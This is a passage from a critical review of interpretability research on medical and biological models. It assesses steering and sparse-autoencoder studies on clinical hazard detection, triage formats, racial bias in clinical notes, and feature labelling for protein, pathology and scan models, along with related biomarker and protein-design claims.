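| Qwen, direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, strength 5 | net gain of 10 | | 3 corrected, 9 lost |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | none |

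The Steerling result is weak evidence about steering, because the model could barely do the task. It flagged 35% of hazardous cases and 30% of benign ones. After the random intervention, it detected 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had caught. Its first answer hardly predicted its second, which is roughly what would happen if someone asked an unreliable model again. The team established Steerling's baseline with random sampling, so rerunning it with no intervention would have been a useful control. Oddly, the best "correction" came from switching hazard concepts off.

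On Qwen, the team also used the logit lens, which converts an activation from an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next word. Words such as "ambulance" never ranked near the top of these predictions, even for hazards that Qwen then identified in its reply. But the team applied the lens just before the reply began, and replies rarely start with such words.

### The SAE that changed nothing

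Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. Released collections such as Gemma Scope use billions of tokens. On average, 1,455 features were active on each token, for an activation of only 3,584 numbers. The Qwen-Scope SAEs for a later Qwen model use 100 features at a time. With so many features active at once, Basu and colleagues' SAE is hardly sparse, and its features are unlikely to correspond to separate concepts.

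The team found 3,695 features significantly associated with hazards, nearly a quarter of the dictionary. Since almost all the hazards came from the written cases, many of these features probably detect the physician's writing style. Even a good hazard feature might not have helped. The team selected features that distinguished hazardous cases from benign ones, and the cases with missed hazards were hazardous too, so those features may already have been near the level the team set them to.

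None of this explains why nothing changed, even when the team doubled the feature levels or altered random features instead. The SAE's reconstruction error alone should change a few answers, and adding a random direction of length 1 at layer 23 changed 14. The paper suggests that information bypassed the edited layer through the residual stream, but the team edited the residual stream itself, which later layers take as input, so there is no obvious way around the edit. Later layers could still have cancelled the change. However, a programming error that kept the edit from reaching the model would explain the result at least as well, and the paper describes no check for one.

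The null result therefore provides almost no evidence about how better SAEs would perform. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) takes a more promising approach with models that write reports on medical images. It selects SAE features by testing which kinds of clinical error they affect, rather than by what they are associated with.

### Did strong steering correct the errors?

Steering at strength 10 raised the number of detected hazards the most, from 65 to 80. The team did not run a random control at this strength because it ran out of computing time. At strength 5, steering along the chosen direction increased detections by 10, while steering along a random one reduced them by 6, which is reasonable evidence that the direction matters. However, as in Tahimic and Cheng's experiment on code, a single random direction isn't enough to establish how unusual the chosen one is.

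More seriously, Basu and colleagues omit the false alarms. They report how steering changed the answers for the 144 hazardous cases but not for the 256 benign ones. A model that answered "call 911" for every patient would correct all 79 misses and lose no detections, so it would score perfectly. The direction may simply make Qwen more likely to recommend urgent care.

Steering may also change only the model's wording. Basu and colleagues computed the direction from hazards that the original phrase search counted as caught or missed, but in about half of the "missed" cases the model had apparently given acceptable advice in words the search didn't recognize. Part of the direction could therefore represent the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's provider". They argue that the flawed search doesn't bias their estimates because it applies equally before and after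 steering, but that would hold only if steering did not change the model's phrasing.

The direction also separated caught from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.81, and the paper concludes that the model "knows that it knows". But the paper doesn't describe testing this on cases that weren't used to calculate the direction. Even if the hazards were split at random into groups of 65 and 79, the groups' average activations would differ, and a direction drawn between those averages would separate the same cases fairly well. If activations varied equally along just 34 independent directions, this effect alone would produce a separation as large as the 0.97 standard deviations reported in the paper.

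In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) steered three models that answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. For one of them, MedGemma, a pneumonia direction raised the F1 score from 0.58 to 0.87, but a control direction built from general yes-or-no phrasing, with nothing about pneumonia, raised it just as much. When the team instead chose the best cut-off for each condition on separate images, the model scored 0.89 without steering, and the gain from steering disappeared.

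The experiments also tested 20 random directions for each condition, at the same layer and strength, and several of the chosen directions did no better than the random ones. Only NV-Reason still improved after the cut-offs were adjusted, with its score rising from 0.769 to 0.873. Of the 624 test images, 390 showed pneumonia, so labelling every image as pneumonia also scores 0.769. Without steering, NV-Reason gave almost no probability to either "Yes" or "No". Steering may have mostly helped it answer in the required form, which is useful, rather than diagnose more accurately.

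Basu and colleagues' general conclusion may still be right. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,273 medical exam questions, states a similar conclusion in its title. Its results also show how noisy these comparisons can be. Even with no intervention and very little randomness in sampling, accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, a difference of about 43 questions. Basu and colleagues' net gain at strength 10 was 15 cases.

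They suggest using the probe as a separate alarm, with a person reviewing the cases it flags. This avoids the difficulties of steering, but it would need a proper test on real messages, with far more than 12 hazards.

### The same case with two answer formats

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, started from a different explanation, that the test format causes some missed emergencies. They gave three models the same 60 patient descriptions in two versions. In one, the model answered freely. In the other, text after the description asked for a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department). Two language models graded the free answers, and a clinician on the team checked 16 of them.

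| Model | Multiple choice | Free text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 0.45 |

The multiple-choice format lowered the smallest model's accuracy and raised the middle one's. In the 14 cases that Gemma 4B got right only in free text, its multiple-choice answer was B (see a doctor in the next few weeks) when the right answer was C (within 24 to 48 hours). When the team tried every other way of assigning the letters to the four options, average accuracy rose to 69.8%, about the same as in free text, so much of this model's apparent under-triage came from the layout of the answers.

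To find out where in the network the difference arose, Fraile Navarro and colleagues trained probes on SAE features to detect whether a case might need emergency care. Over the tokens of the patient's description, AUROCs were between 0.95 and 1.00 in both formats. This match was inevitable because the models process text from left to right, so a question after the description can't change the activations inside it. The team acknowledges this for its feature comparisons and adds several checks to address it. Putting the answer options before the description would properly test whether the format changes how a model processes a case. The team moved the instructions to the front in a separate experiment, but not to make this comparison.

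At the last token before the answer, the probe's AUROC was about 0.87 for Gemma 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 12B and 0.53 for Qwen with multiple choice. The SAE features that respond to medical content were inactive there in all 60 cases. The team also used a natural language autoencoder, an Anthropic tool that describes an activation in words, on Gemma 12B. Its descriptions were mainly about medicine over the patient's text, but at the answer token all 60 were mainly about the quiz format, with medicine as a secondary subject.

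However, information about urgency was about as weak at the last token in free text, with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49, so the multiple-choice text can't explain the drop. Qwen's result also isn't good evidence that the information was missing. Qwen chose an acceptable letter 75% of the time immediately after the last token, so something about urgency must have reached its output. The probe could have missed it because the team examined a layer before the last one, the SAE failed to reconstruct about a third of the activation, and 60 cases are few for a probe choosing among 65,536 features.

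Fraile Navarro and colleagues locate the strongest correlates of the format effect near the answer, but they don't claim to have found the cause. They say that clinical representations they didn't measure may also differ between formats. When they removed or steered against format-related features in Gemma 4B, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they confirmed that the edit reached the model and measured its size. Removing the features took away only about 0.4% of the activation on average, so the small effect is unsurprising. They next plan to patch activations at the answer token from one format into the other.

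They see these failed interventions as consistent with Basu and colleagues' results. That is partly fair, but the edits were weak and targeted the answer format, not urgency. The study supports Basu and colleagues more directly on readout, because it finds information about urgency in three other models. It also raises a problem for Basu and colleagues' explanation of the gap. Their probe averaged over every token in the message, while their steering acted on the last one, so a high probe score doesn't mean that the information is available where they intervened. The 60 cases don't test whether steering can correct a model that misses hazards.

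### Similar gaps in what models write

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap without examining activations. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, they had six models assign an urgency level from 1 to 5 as a conversation between a nurse and a patient unfolded. They measured agreement with the correct level on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger errors penalized more. The best model scored 0.295 on 50 conversations when the models could choose at what point to commit to an answer. Three emergency clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943.

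The models relied mostly on the first four turns, in which the patient gives the reason for coming. Deleting later turns made almost no difference. In the four open models, the typical probability of the correct level fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value as the models received more evidence. Yet models could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked. Srirag and colleagues conclude that models extract the evidence but fail to integrate it. This is plausible, but Claude and GPT-5.5 extracted the warning signs, while the probabilities came from the open models. The experiment would be stronger if it had used the same models for both.

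*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, uses the phrase "knowledge-to-action gap" more narrowly, for cases where the written reasoning mentions the correct next step but the final decision doesn't follow it. This happened in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. Basu and colleagues use nearly the same name, but their 53-point gap can't be compared with these percentages. A clinician can see this narrower kind of gap by reading the answer, without a probe.

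### Race in clinical notes

Researchers studying bias often find information inside a model that it shouldn't use. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for features related to race in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using Gemma Scope SAEs and hospital discharge summaries from patients recorded as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, but a single feature predicted the patient's recorded race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

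They found that published labels often fit medical text badly. A feature labelled as vehicle maintenance was active on text about heart valve replacements, and one labelled as highways was active on text about blood flow, apparently because of the word "bypass". They had another language model write new labels from clinical examples. Berkowitz and colleagues' drug study would have benefited from the same step.

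The race feature was active on "Black" and "African American", and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. This discovery is useful because nobody had to specify those associations beforehand, but it doesn't establish where they come from. The model may link Black patients with crime, or the SAE may have combined several concepts that the model keeps partly separate. Training a second SAE would help distinguish these explanations.

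Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened the feature while the models read 500 hospital notes and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points. The models' written explanations never mentioned race as a reason, but the models wrote them after answering, so the explanations may have justified an answer already given.

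The feature is also active on gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so strengthening it could suggest violence directly, without any inference from race. The paper, however, describes this as changing only the patient's race. The white features are a weak control because they came from later layers, and the steering strength in the larger model was 15 times as high. A simpler test would be to write "African-American" or "white" into each note and ask the same question about belligerence.

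Ahsan and Wallace did make that kind of edit for other tasks, and the effects were much smaller. They asked the models whether a patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or uterine fibroids, and whether a patient in pain should receive medication. Changing the stated race shifted the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" by 0.15 to 0.51, which would move a 50% chance of "Yes" to between 54% and 62%. All the differences were statistically significant, but their direction varied. The smaller model was slightly more likely to recommend pain medication for Black patients, and the larger one slightly less.

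They also tried to reduce the bias by switching race features off. In the first test, the models invented patients with a given condition.

| Condition | Black patients, no change | With an anti-bias prompt | With the race feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature had a larger effect than prompting. The paper treats lower percentages as better but gives no target based on how common each condition is among Black patients. It also reports no result for removing an unrelated feature, so some of the change could come from passing the activations through the SAE.

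The advantage disappeared when the models judged real notes. Removing all seven or nine race-related features had no effect on the racial gap in three of the five comparisons and reduced it by only 0.03 and 0.05 in the others. Removing them in five layers at once did not help. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five, although for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the model more likely to flag white patients. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex notes, information about race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, removing all of it could also remove information that a doctor needs.

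Basu and colleagues' data are another reason for caution about bias found inside a model. When they added a race or ethnicity to the written vignettes, hundreds of Steerling's concepts responded differently. Sensitivity ranged from 37.1% for Hispanic patients to 48.5% for Black patients, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.24). The model is too unreliable for the study to establish or rule out a difference in care.

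*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) tries a different way of steering and tests clinical classifiers by swapping the patient's gender. It reports that the method reduces errors caused by irrelevant details but doesn't eliminate them, and it recommends further validation before any hospital uses the method.

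## Naming features and testing discoveries in biology and medical imaging

A clinician can see at once that "vehicle maintenance" is the wrong label for a feature that is active on notes about heart valves, but a wrong label is much harder to notice when the feature responds to amino acids or stained tissue. Biologists and imaging researchers label such features by matching them to an annotated database, asking experts to look at examples, or having a language model write a description. A good prediction score isn't enough if they hope to learn biology from the model, because they also need to know what the feature represents.

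### Matching features to annotated proteins

*InterPLM* uses Swiss-Prot, the curated protein database, as its reference. Simon and Zou trained SAEs on the smallest version of ESM-2, turning each activation of 320 numbers into 10,240 features. Across 50,000 proteins, they compared every feature with 433 annotated concepts, such as binding sites and domains (sections of a protein with their own structure and often their own function). A feature matched a concept if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 on each half of the proteins.

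Simon and Zou changed how F1 is calculated because ordinary recall can understate how well a feature detects protein domains. For example, one feature is active at just two positions in a kind of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. It finds every such domain in the test set, but its ordinary recall is 0.011 because it misses nearly all of the amino acids. Simon and Zou count a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it, which raises the recall to 1. They still calculate precision over single amino acids.

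This makes the threshold rather lenient. A feature with a recall of 1 passes if its precision exceeds one third, so nearly two thirds of the positions where a "zinc-binding" feature is active could lie outside any annotated zinc-binding site.

| | SAE features | Neurons | SAE features, shuffled ESM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matched to a concept, best layer | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
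| Share matched | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| Different concepts matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

The preprint presents the contrast between 2,548 features and 46 neurons as strong evidence of superposition. Much of that contrast comes from having 32 times as many features as neurons, since the counts represent 25% of all features and 14% of all neurons. The number of different concepts matched is better evidence, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to match each one. Scoring 10,240 random directions on the same activations would be a fairer comparison.

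The shuffled network is a much better control. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within ESM-2's weights, trained new SAEs and repeated the matching. None of the new features matched a biological concept, though hundreds matched individual amino acids. Heap and colleagues' random language models likewise gave mostly single-word features, but matching against Swiss-Prot can distinguish such features from learned ones, because its annotations include binding sites, which depend on more than one amino acid. This is good evidence that the matched features reflect something ESM-2 learned in training.

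Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, studied a larger ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. They called a feature family-specific if it could identify members of a protein family (proteins with a shared ancestor) with an F1 above 0.7 at some activation cut-off. This threshold isn't necessarily stricter than the 0.5 in *InterPLM*, because they scored whole proteins instead of positions. To account for related proteins, they grouped those with at least 30% of their sequence in common. *InterPLM* describes an even split but no such grouping, so close relatives could appear in both halves, which would make a match that holds in both weaker evidence.

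Choosing the best cut-off for each feature can also make matches to small families misleading. If the protein that most activates a feature is the only member of its family in the data, a cut-off just below that protein's value gives perfect precision and recall, whatever the feature represents. This rule therefore needs a minimum family size. *InterPLM* uses a similar safeguard, keeping only concepts that appear in more than 10 domains or 1,500 amino acids.

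The database also limits which features can be named. Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of *InterPLM*'s features across all layers. Databases cover short functional patterns especially poorly. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main curated collection contained about 350 of them as of 2025. An unmatched feature may represent unrecorded biology, a mixture of several things, or nothing.

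### How chance matches arise

Comparing 10,240 features with 433 concepts makes 4,433,920 pairs. Suppose a much smaller study used 20 proteins and every feature was meaningless, switching on or off for each protein like a coin toss. Each feature would have a 0.6% chance of agreeing with a given label on at least 16 of the 20 proteins. About 26,200 of the pairs would agree that often, and about four would agree on all 20, so a paper that printed only the best matches would look very convincing.

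Testing the 26,200 pairs on 20 new proteins would still leave about 155 pairs. Testing them on 100 new proteins, with the same requirement of 80% agreement, would almost certainly leave none. The exact odds differ for real features, which are active much less often than a tossed coin lands heads. But *InterPLM* has 25,000 proteins in each half and a shuffled control that went through the same matching, so most of its 2,548 matches are unlikely to be due to luck.

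Testing a feature on more proteins won't show whether its label is right if the property it detects tends to occur with others. For example, many proteins with zinc fingers, small structures that hold a zinc atom, also bind DNA and work in the cell's nucleus. A feature that detects any one of these properties will match the labels for all three, however many new proteins a researcher tests. To find out which label is right, the researcher needs proteins that bind zinc but not DNA, and proteins that bind DNA but not zinc.

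In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with models of gene activity in single cells. They traced each prediction of a cell's type back to the genes that influenced it most and compared those genes with known markers of the cell type. The influential genes matched the markers much better than genes ranked by activity alone. But some of the models receive a cell's genes as a list, ordered from most to least active, and the genes early in the list had the most influence. A gene could be influential because it is informative or because it comes early. They conclude that such findings depend strongly on the chosen biological reference, baseline and null model (the rule for what chance would produce).

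### What experts see

Adams and colleagues also named features by looking at them, using a viewer they built that lines up the proteins on which a feature is most active and colours their structures. In a blinded comparison, experts rated about 80% of the SAE features as interpretable, but far fewer of the neurons. The individual examples are weaker evidence, because Adams and colleagues chose which layers to discuss partly by how interpretable they found the features there.

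They then trained probes on the features for four tasks and inspected the features with the largest weights. The probes did about as well as probes on ESM-2's own activations, and somewhat better for predicting local structure. For proteins that end up in the nucleus, several top features were active on the short sequences that cells use to send proteins there. For heat stability, many of the top features simply detected particular amino acids, such as glutamine, which is known to be rarer in heat-stable proteins. This suggests that the probe's predictions rely more on the protein's composition than on its physics.

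Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) at the company PathAI described their pathology paper, *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, as the first work of its kind in medical imaging. A later version, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, reports that individual features correlate strongly with the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes, two kinds of immune cell, in a piece of tissue. A control model trained on natural images had no such features, so not every competent image model produces them.

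A correlation with a cell count is weak evidence for a feature's name. Inflamed tissue tends to contain more plasma cells and more lymphocytes, so a feature for inflammation in general would correlate with both counts. Testing on tissue with many plasma cells and few lymphocytes would help show whether a feature tracks plasma cells, lymphocytes or inflammation in general.

*Histoscope*, an open tool for inspecting features of colorectal tissue, tested expert judgement more directly by having two pathologists rate panels of features in a blinded study. They judged 82% of the panels to show a single concept, including all 50 features that the tool had labelled that way. They also accepted 32 features that the tool had not labelled as single concepts, so the label is reliable when it appears but misses many usable features.

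Raters who accept most panels will often agree by chance. If two pathologists each accepted a random 82% of panels, they would agree on about 70% of them. Medical researchers therefore prefer kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Testing pathologists on panels of randomly chosen tissue would also be useful, since it would show how readily they find a theme. Pathologists could also agree that a panel shows one thing but disagree about what it is.

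The largest pathology dictionary so far comes from Kim and colleagues' *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (2026). They trained an SAE called PICASSO on more than 120 million patches of tissue from 32 types of cancer and present its features as an atlas of visual concepts. The atlas is meant partly to help pathologists see which tissue patterns a clinical model relies on. The large training set does little to show that the feature names are right, and if other laboratories reuse the atlas, they will copy any mistakes in it, much as the drug study took its footwear label from Neuronpedia.

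### Ten features for medical scans

Wesp and colleagues trained SAEs on BiomedParse, a model trained on medical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. They used 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans and kept all the scans from three of the ten institutions for testing, a stricter split than most of these studies use.

Every slice came with a list of the organs it shows. For each feature, Wesp and colleagues took the ten slices that activated it most and used the Jaccard index to measure how much the slices' organ lists overlapped. They called a feature coherent if the overlap exceeded the average for randomly chosen sets of ten slices. In BiomedParse's dictionary, 3,682 features were coherent, and 2,610 of those belonged to the deepest level, which holds the most specific features.

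Beating the average is a weak test, since roughly half of all random sets would also beat it. Requiring more overlap than 95% of random sets would be much stronger evidence. The slices also aren't independent, because each scan supplies almost 500 of them on average. Ten neighbouring slices of one person's abdomen show nearly the same organs, so a feature that only detects that scan could pass. The paper doesn't mention a limit on how many of the ten slices may come from one scan.

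Wesp and colleagues also ran an untrained BiomedParse with random weights, and tried 32 SAE settings for each model. A score combining coherence with specificity to a few organs ranged from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, from 0.036 to 0.394 for the trained BiomedParse, and from 0.038 to 0.202 for the random network. Every DINOv3 setting scored clearly above the random network, but the trained BiomedParse's worst settings did no better than random, although Wesp and colleagues describe the random network as well below both trained models.

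The paper's main result is that ten features recover up to 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance at recognising anatomy. The full activation, with 1,536 numbers, has an AUROC of 0.907, so the ten features score about 0.80. That is a good result for ten numbers, but the percentage overstates it because guessing scores 0.5, which is already 55% of 0.907. Counting only the part above guessing, the ten features recover about 73%. By the paper's measure, SAEs on the random network would recover 67% to 72%, with AUROCs of 0.606 to 0.651.

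The study supports the claim that a few features carry information about which part of the body a slice shows. It can't establish that they would help a radiologist find a tumour, because the dataset contains only normal anatomy.

### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can describe features that match nothing in a database. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions for 1,200 of their features from examples of proteins that activated each one strongly, weakly or not at all. Claude then used each description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72.

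This is a fair test on new examples, but it checks only part of each description. Claude predicted a feature's highest activation anywhere in a protein, not where that activation occurs. The description "Active at the catalytic site of kinases" would score well for any feature that responds to kinases, even one that responds to a different part of them. Simon and Zou don't report the same test on their shuffled network, where it would be most informative because descriptions scored well on Heap and colleagues' random language models.

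Wesp and colleagues had the medical model MedGemma describe the 100 most coherent features of each image model, using five slices and their metadata for each feature. A second run of MedGemma saw the same slices and ranked the correct description against four from other features. It put the correct one first for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, where guessing would give 20. Because the second run saw the same images that the descriptions came from, the test shows that the descriptions fit those images, but not that they predict which new images will activate the features. The wrong answers may also have been easy to reject, since a description of a head MRI clearly doesn't fit slices from an abdominal CT. No person rated the descriptions, and Wesp and colleagues list expert evaluation as a next step.

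GPT-5 described all 16,384 features in the dictionary for the protein model ESMC-6B. According to Hu and colleagues, the descriptions fall into 14 categories, including structural motifs (3,096 features), sites that bind other molecules (2,984) and catalytic function (1,189). Swiss-Prot concepts had labelled fewer than a fifth of *InterPLM*'s features. The two results come from different dictionaries, but a labeller that describes every feature will also describe the meaningless ones.

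Hu and colleagues offer some indirect support for the descriptions. They looked for the features that best distinguish each class of enzyme and found that their descriptions made sense. For hydrolases, enzymes that use water to break chemical bonds, the top feature's description mentions the geometry of a catalytic site typical of many hydrolases. But knowing whether this feature is active supplies at most about 5% of the information needed to tell hydrolases from other enzymes. The description could still be accurate, since the feature may cover only one kind of hydrolase, but the relationship is too weak to confirm it.

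A feature's name eventually has to work for other people on new data. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages (viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome), tests this for one SAE feature in the DNA model Evo 2. Evo 2's developers had identified the feature as a prophage detector. It was active in the right regions of some of the benchmark's genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. The name was roughly right, but an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2 was better at finding prophages, with an average Matthews correlation of 0.680 against the feature's 0.636.

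### Small discoveries about proteins

If a feature is active where the database has no annotation, the database may be incomplete. Simon and Zou found a feature for the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the annotation, and InterPro, another protein database, lists a Nudix motif in the exception. They used a second feature to find an unlabelled domain in the same way. A third feature pointed to possible binding sites that no database had recorded, which they say still need validation.

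Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked whether BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have found the missing Nudix label. They also asked whether TrEMBL, a database of automatic annotations, already contained it. These are the right baselines for judging whether the features are useful. The two confirmed cases are good evidence that the features have the right names, but the confirmation came from InterPro, so the information already existed elsewhere. The binding sites would be a discovery if an experiment confirmed them.

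Adams and colleagues call their leads hypotheses. They predicted which human proteins hamster cells can produce, because drug companies use these cells to make protein drugs. The feature most predictive of failure is active on a site that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and they suggest that such proteins might disrupt the hamster cell's metabolism. This is a reasonable guess, but proteins that bind ATP may differ from the rest in many other ways. Another feature helps predict which proteins sit in membranes and is active on runs of the amino acid alanine, for no known reason. Adams and colleagues leave open whether this is new biology or a flaw in the data or the model.

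*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features associated with high melting temperatures in nanobodies. Some corresponded to known stabilisers, such as the chemical bridges between pairs of cysteines, and others pointed to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. A fairly obvious way to test these new links is to change those amino acids and measure the melting temperature again.

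### From a model to DNA fragment length

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* makes a much larger claim. Goodfire published it in January 2026 with Prima Mente, a company that develops blood tests for brain disease. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente's model Pleiades processes these fragments along with their methylation, chemical marks that affect which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades predicts whether a blood sample came from someone with Alzheimer's. Its training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of them patients and the rest controls of similar age and sex.

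Goodfire used probes to show that Pleiades' last layer contains accurate information about each fragment's methylation and length. The team then trained an SAE on that layer and identified the most influential features by using gradients to estimate how much a small change in each would change the prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

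The team could then build a classifier without using the model. It computed seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate predictors. It then resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 predictors that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples. The final classifier was a logistic regression on those 11 predictors. Goodfire tested it on 25 people from OPTIMA, an independent cohort with different ages and a different method of diagnosis.

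| Measures in the classifier | AUROC on 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The independent cohort is the best part of the design, and GeoSAE's prediction of Alzheimer's disease lacked one. But it has only 25 people. If 12 are patients and 13 are controls, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUROC by 0.08. The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so the classifier probably carries some information, but its true AUROC could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take roughly 330 people.

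Goodfire also says that fragment length generalises better than the older kinds of marker. The intervals overlap heavily, and a rough calculation that treats the scores as independent gives p = 0.16 for the difference between length and methylation. A paired comparison on the same people might give stronger evidence, but the post doesn't report one. The resampling also doesn't do much to rule out flukes, because every sample comes from the same 81 people, and a predictor that happens to separate them will keep being chosen.

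Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. For example, if blood sits too long before a laboratory processes it, white blood cells can burst and add longer DNA. Goodfire ranked the regions within each person, so a change that lengthened every fragment equally would not affect the result, but a change that affected some regions more than others could. The classifier scored 0.51 on a separate Parkinson's dataset, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. The score could equally mean that the classifier fails on samples from elsewhere. Including a few Alzheimer's patients in the same dataset would have settled the question.

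### Would a simpler analysis have found it?

Researchers already knew a good deal about fragment length. The post cites 2016 work on how the lengths reflect the way DNA wraps around proteins, with a typical length of 167 DNA letters, and 2019 work on using fragment patterns to detect cancer. Prima Mente also knew that its training data contained this signal. Goodfire presents only the systematic use of fragment length for Alzheimer's disease as new.

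The final classifier uses only the lengths and a logistic regression, without Pleiades or an SAE. Someone familiar with the cancer work could have tried the same measures on the same 81 people. Goodfire compared length, methylation and cell types using one selection procedure, and anyone who had included length in such a comparison would have seen it perform best.

Goodfire claims only that interpretability helps researchers decide what to test first. The team expected methylation to dominate and changed its priorities after looking inside the model. Peng and colleagues recommend using SAEs in a similar way, and the hypothesis can be tested in people without trusting the SAE. Researchers could measure how much the method helped by giving other analysts the same data and the cancer literature, but not the model, and seeing how soon they try fragment length.

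Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire sells interpretability work to companies that build models, and its sales page, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The page mentions the independent cohort but not that it had 25 people or how wide the intervals were. The post gives a much more candid account, describing the work as an early proof of concept and saying that validation in larger cohorts is under way.

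GEN, a biotechnology magazine, also describes DNA fragmentation patterns as a new class of marker for Alzheimer's disease. Its article draws on an interview with Prima Mente's co-founder, so it isn't an independent assessment. It reports that Pleiades is being used in a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK. Such a study could test the finding properly if it compared fragment length with p-tau217, a protein that doctors can already measure in blood. A new marker is useful only if it adds information to that test or costs much less.

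### Protein designs and laboratory measurements

Proteins allow a more direct test, because a laboratory can make a designed protein and measure what it does. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, used SAE features to design variants of five proteins. They trained a probe on only 24 measured variants, found the features with the largest weights, strengthened them in ESM-2 and read off the new sequence. They report that this steering produced the best variant in five of six datasets (83%).

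In five of the six datasets, however, the score for each design came from another neural network that predicts how well a variant works. Tsui and colleagues made no new proteins, but for the sixth dataset they used measurements from an earlier laboratory study of how strongly a bacterial protein binds to antibodies. That study had tested nearly every combination of amino acids at four positions in the protein. On this dataset's scale, the unmutated protein scores 1.

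| Design method | Average | Average of the top 20% | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering SAE features | 0.67 | 2.18 | 3.89 |
| Search guided by ESM-2 activations | 0.08 | 0.41 | 1.69 |
| Search guided by ESM-2 output scores | 0.15 | 0.76 | 1.69 |
| Random mutations | 0.33 | 1.36 | 3.61 |

The average design binds less well than the protein it started from, though the best designs bind clearly better. Steering easily beat both searches guided by ESM-2, but so did random mutation, so those searches are a poor baseline. Random mutation is a more informative one, and steering's average advantage over it is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05, assuming 50 independent designs from each method). The best random variant scored nearly as high as the best steered one.

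The design can't isolate the SAE's contribution either, because Tsui and colleagues steered the SAE features but used a different search method for the ESM-2 baselines. Steering along a direction taken directly from ESM-2's activations would show whether the SAE helps. Their prediction results suggest a modest benefit when data are scarce. Probes on SAE features beat both ESM-2 baselines in 58% of the prediction tests, though some wins were as narrow as 0.82 against 0.81.

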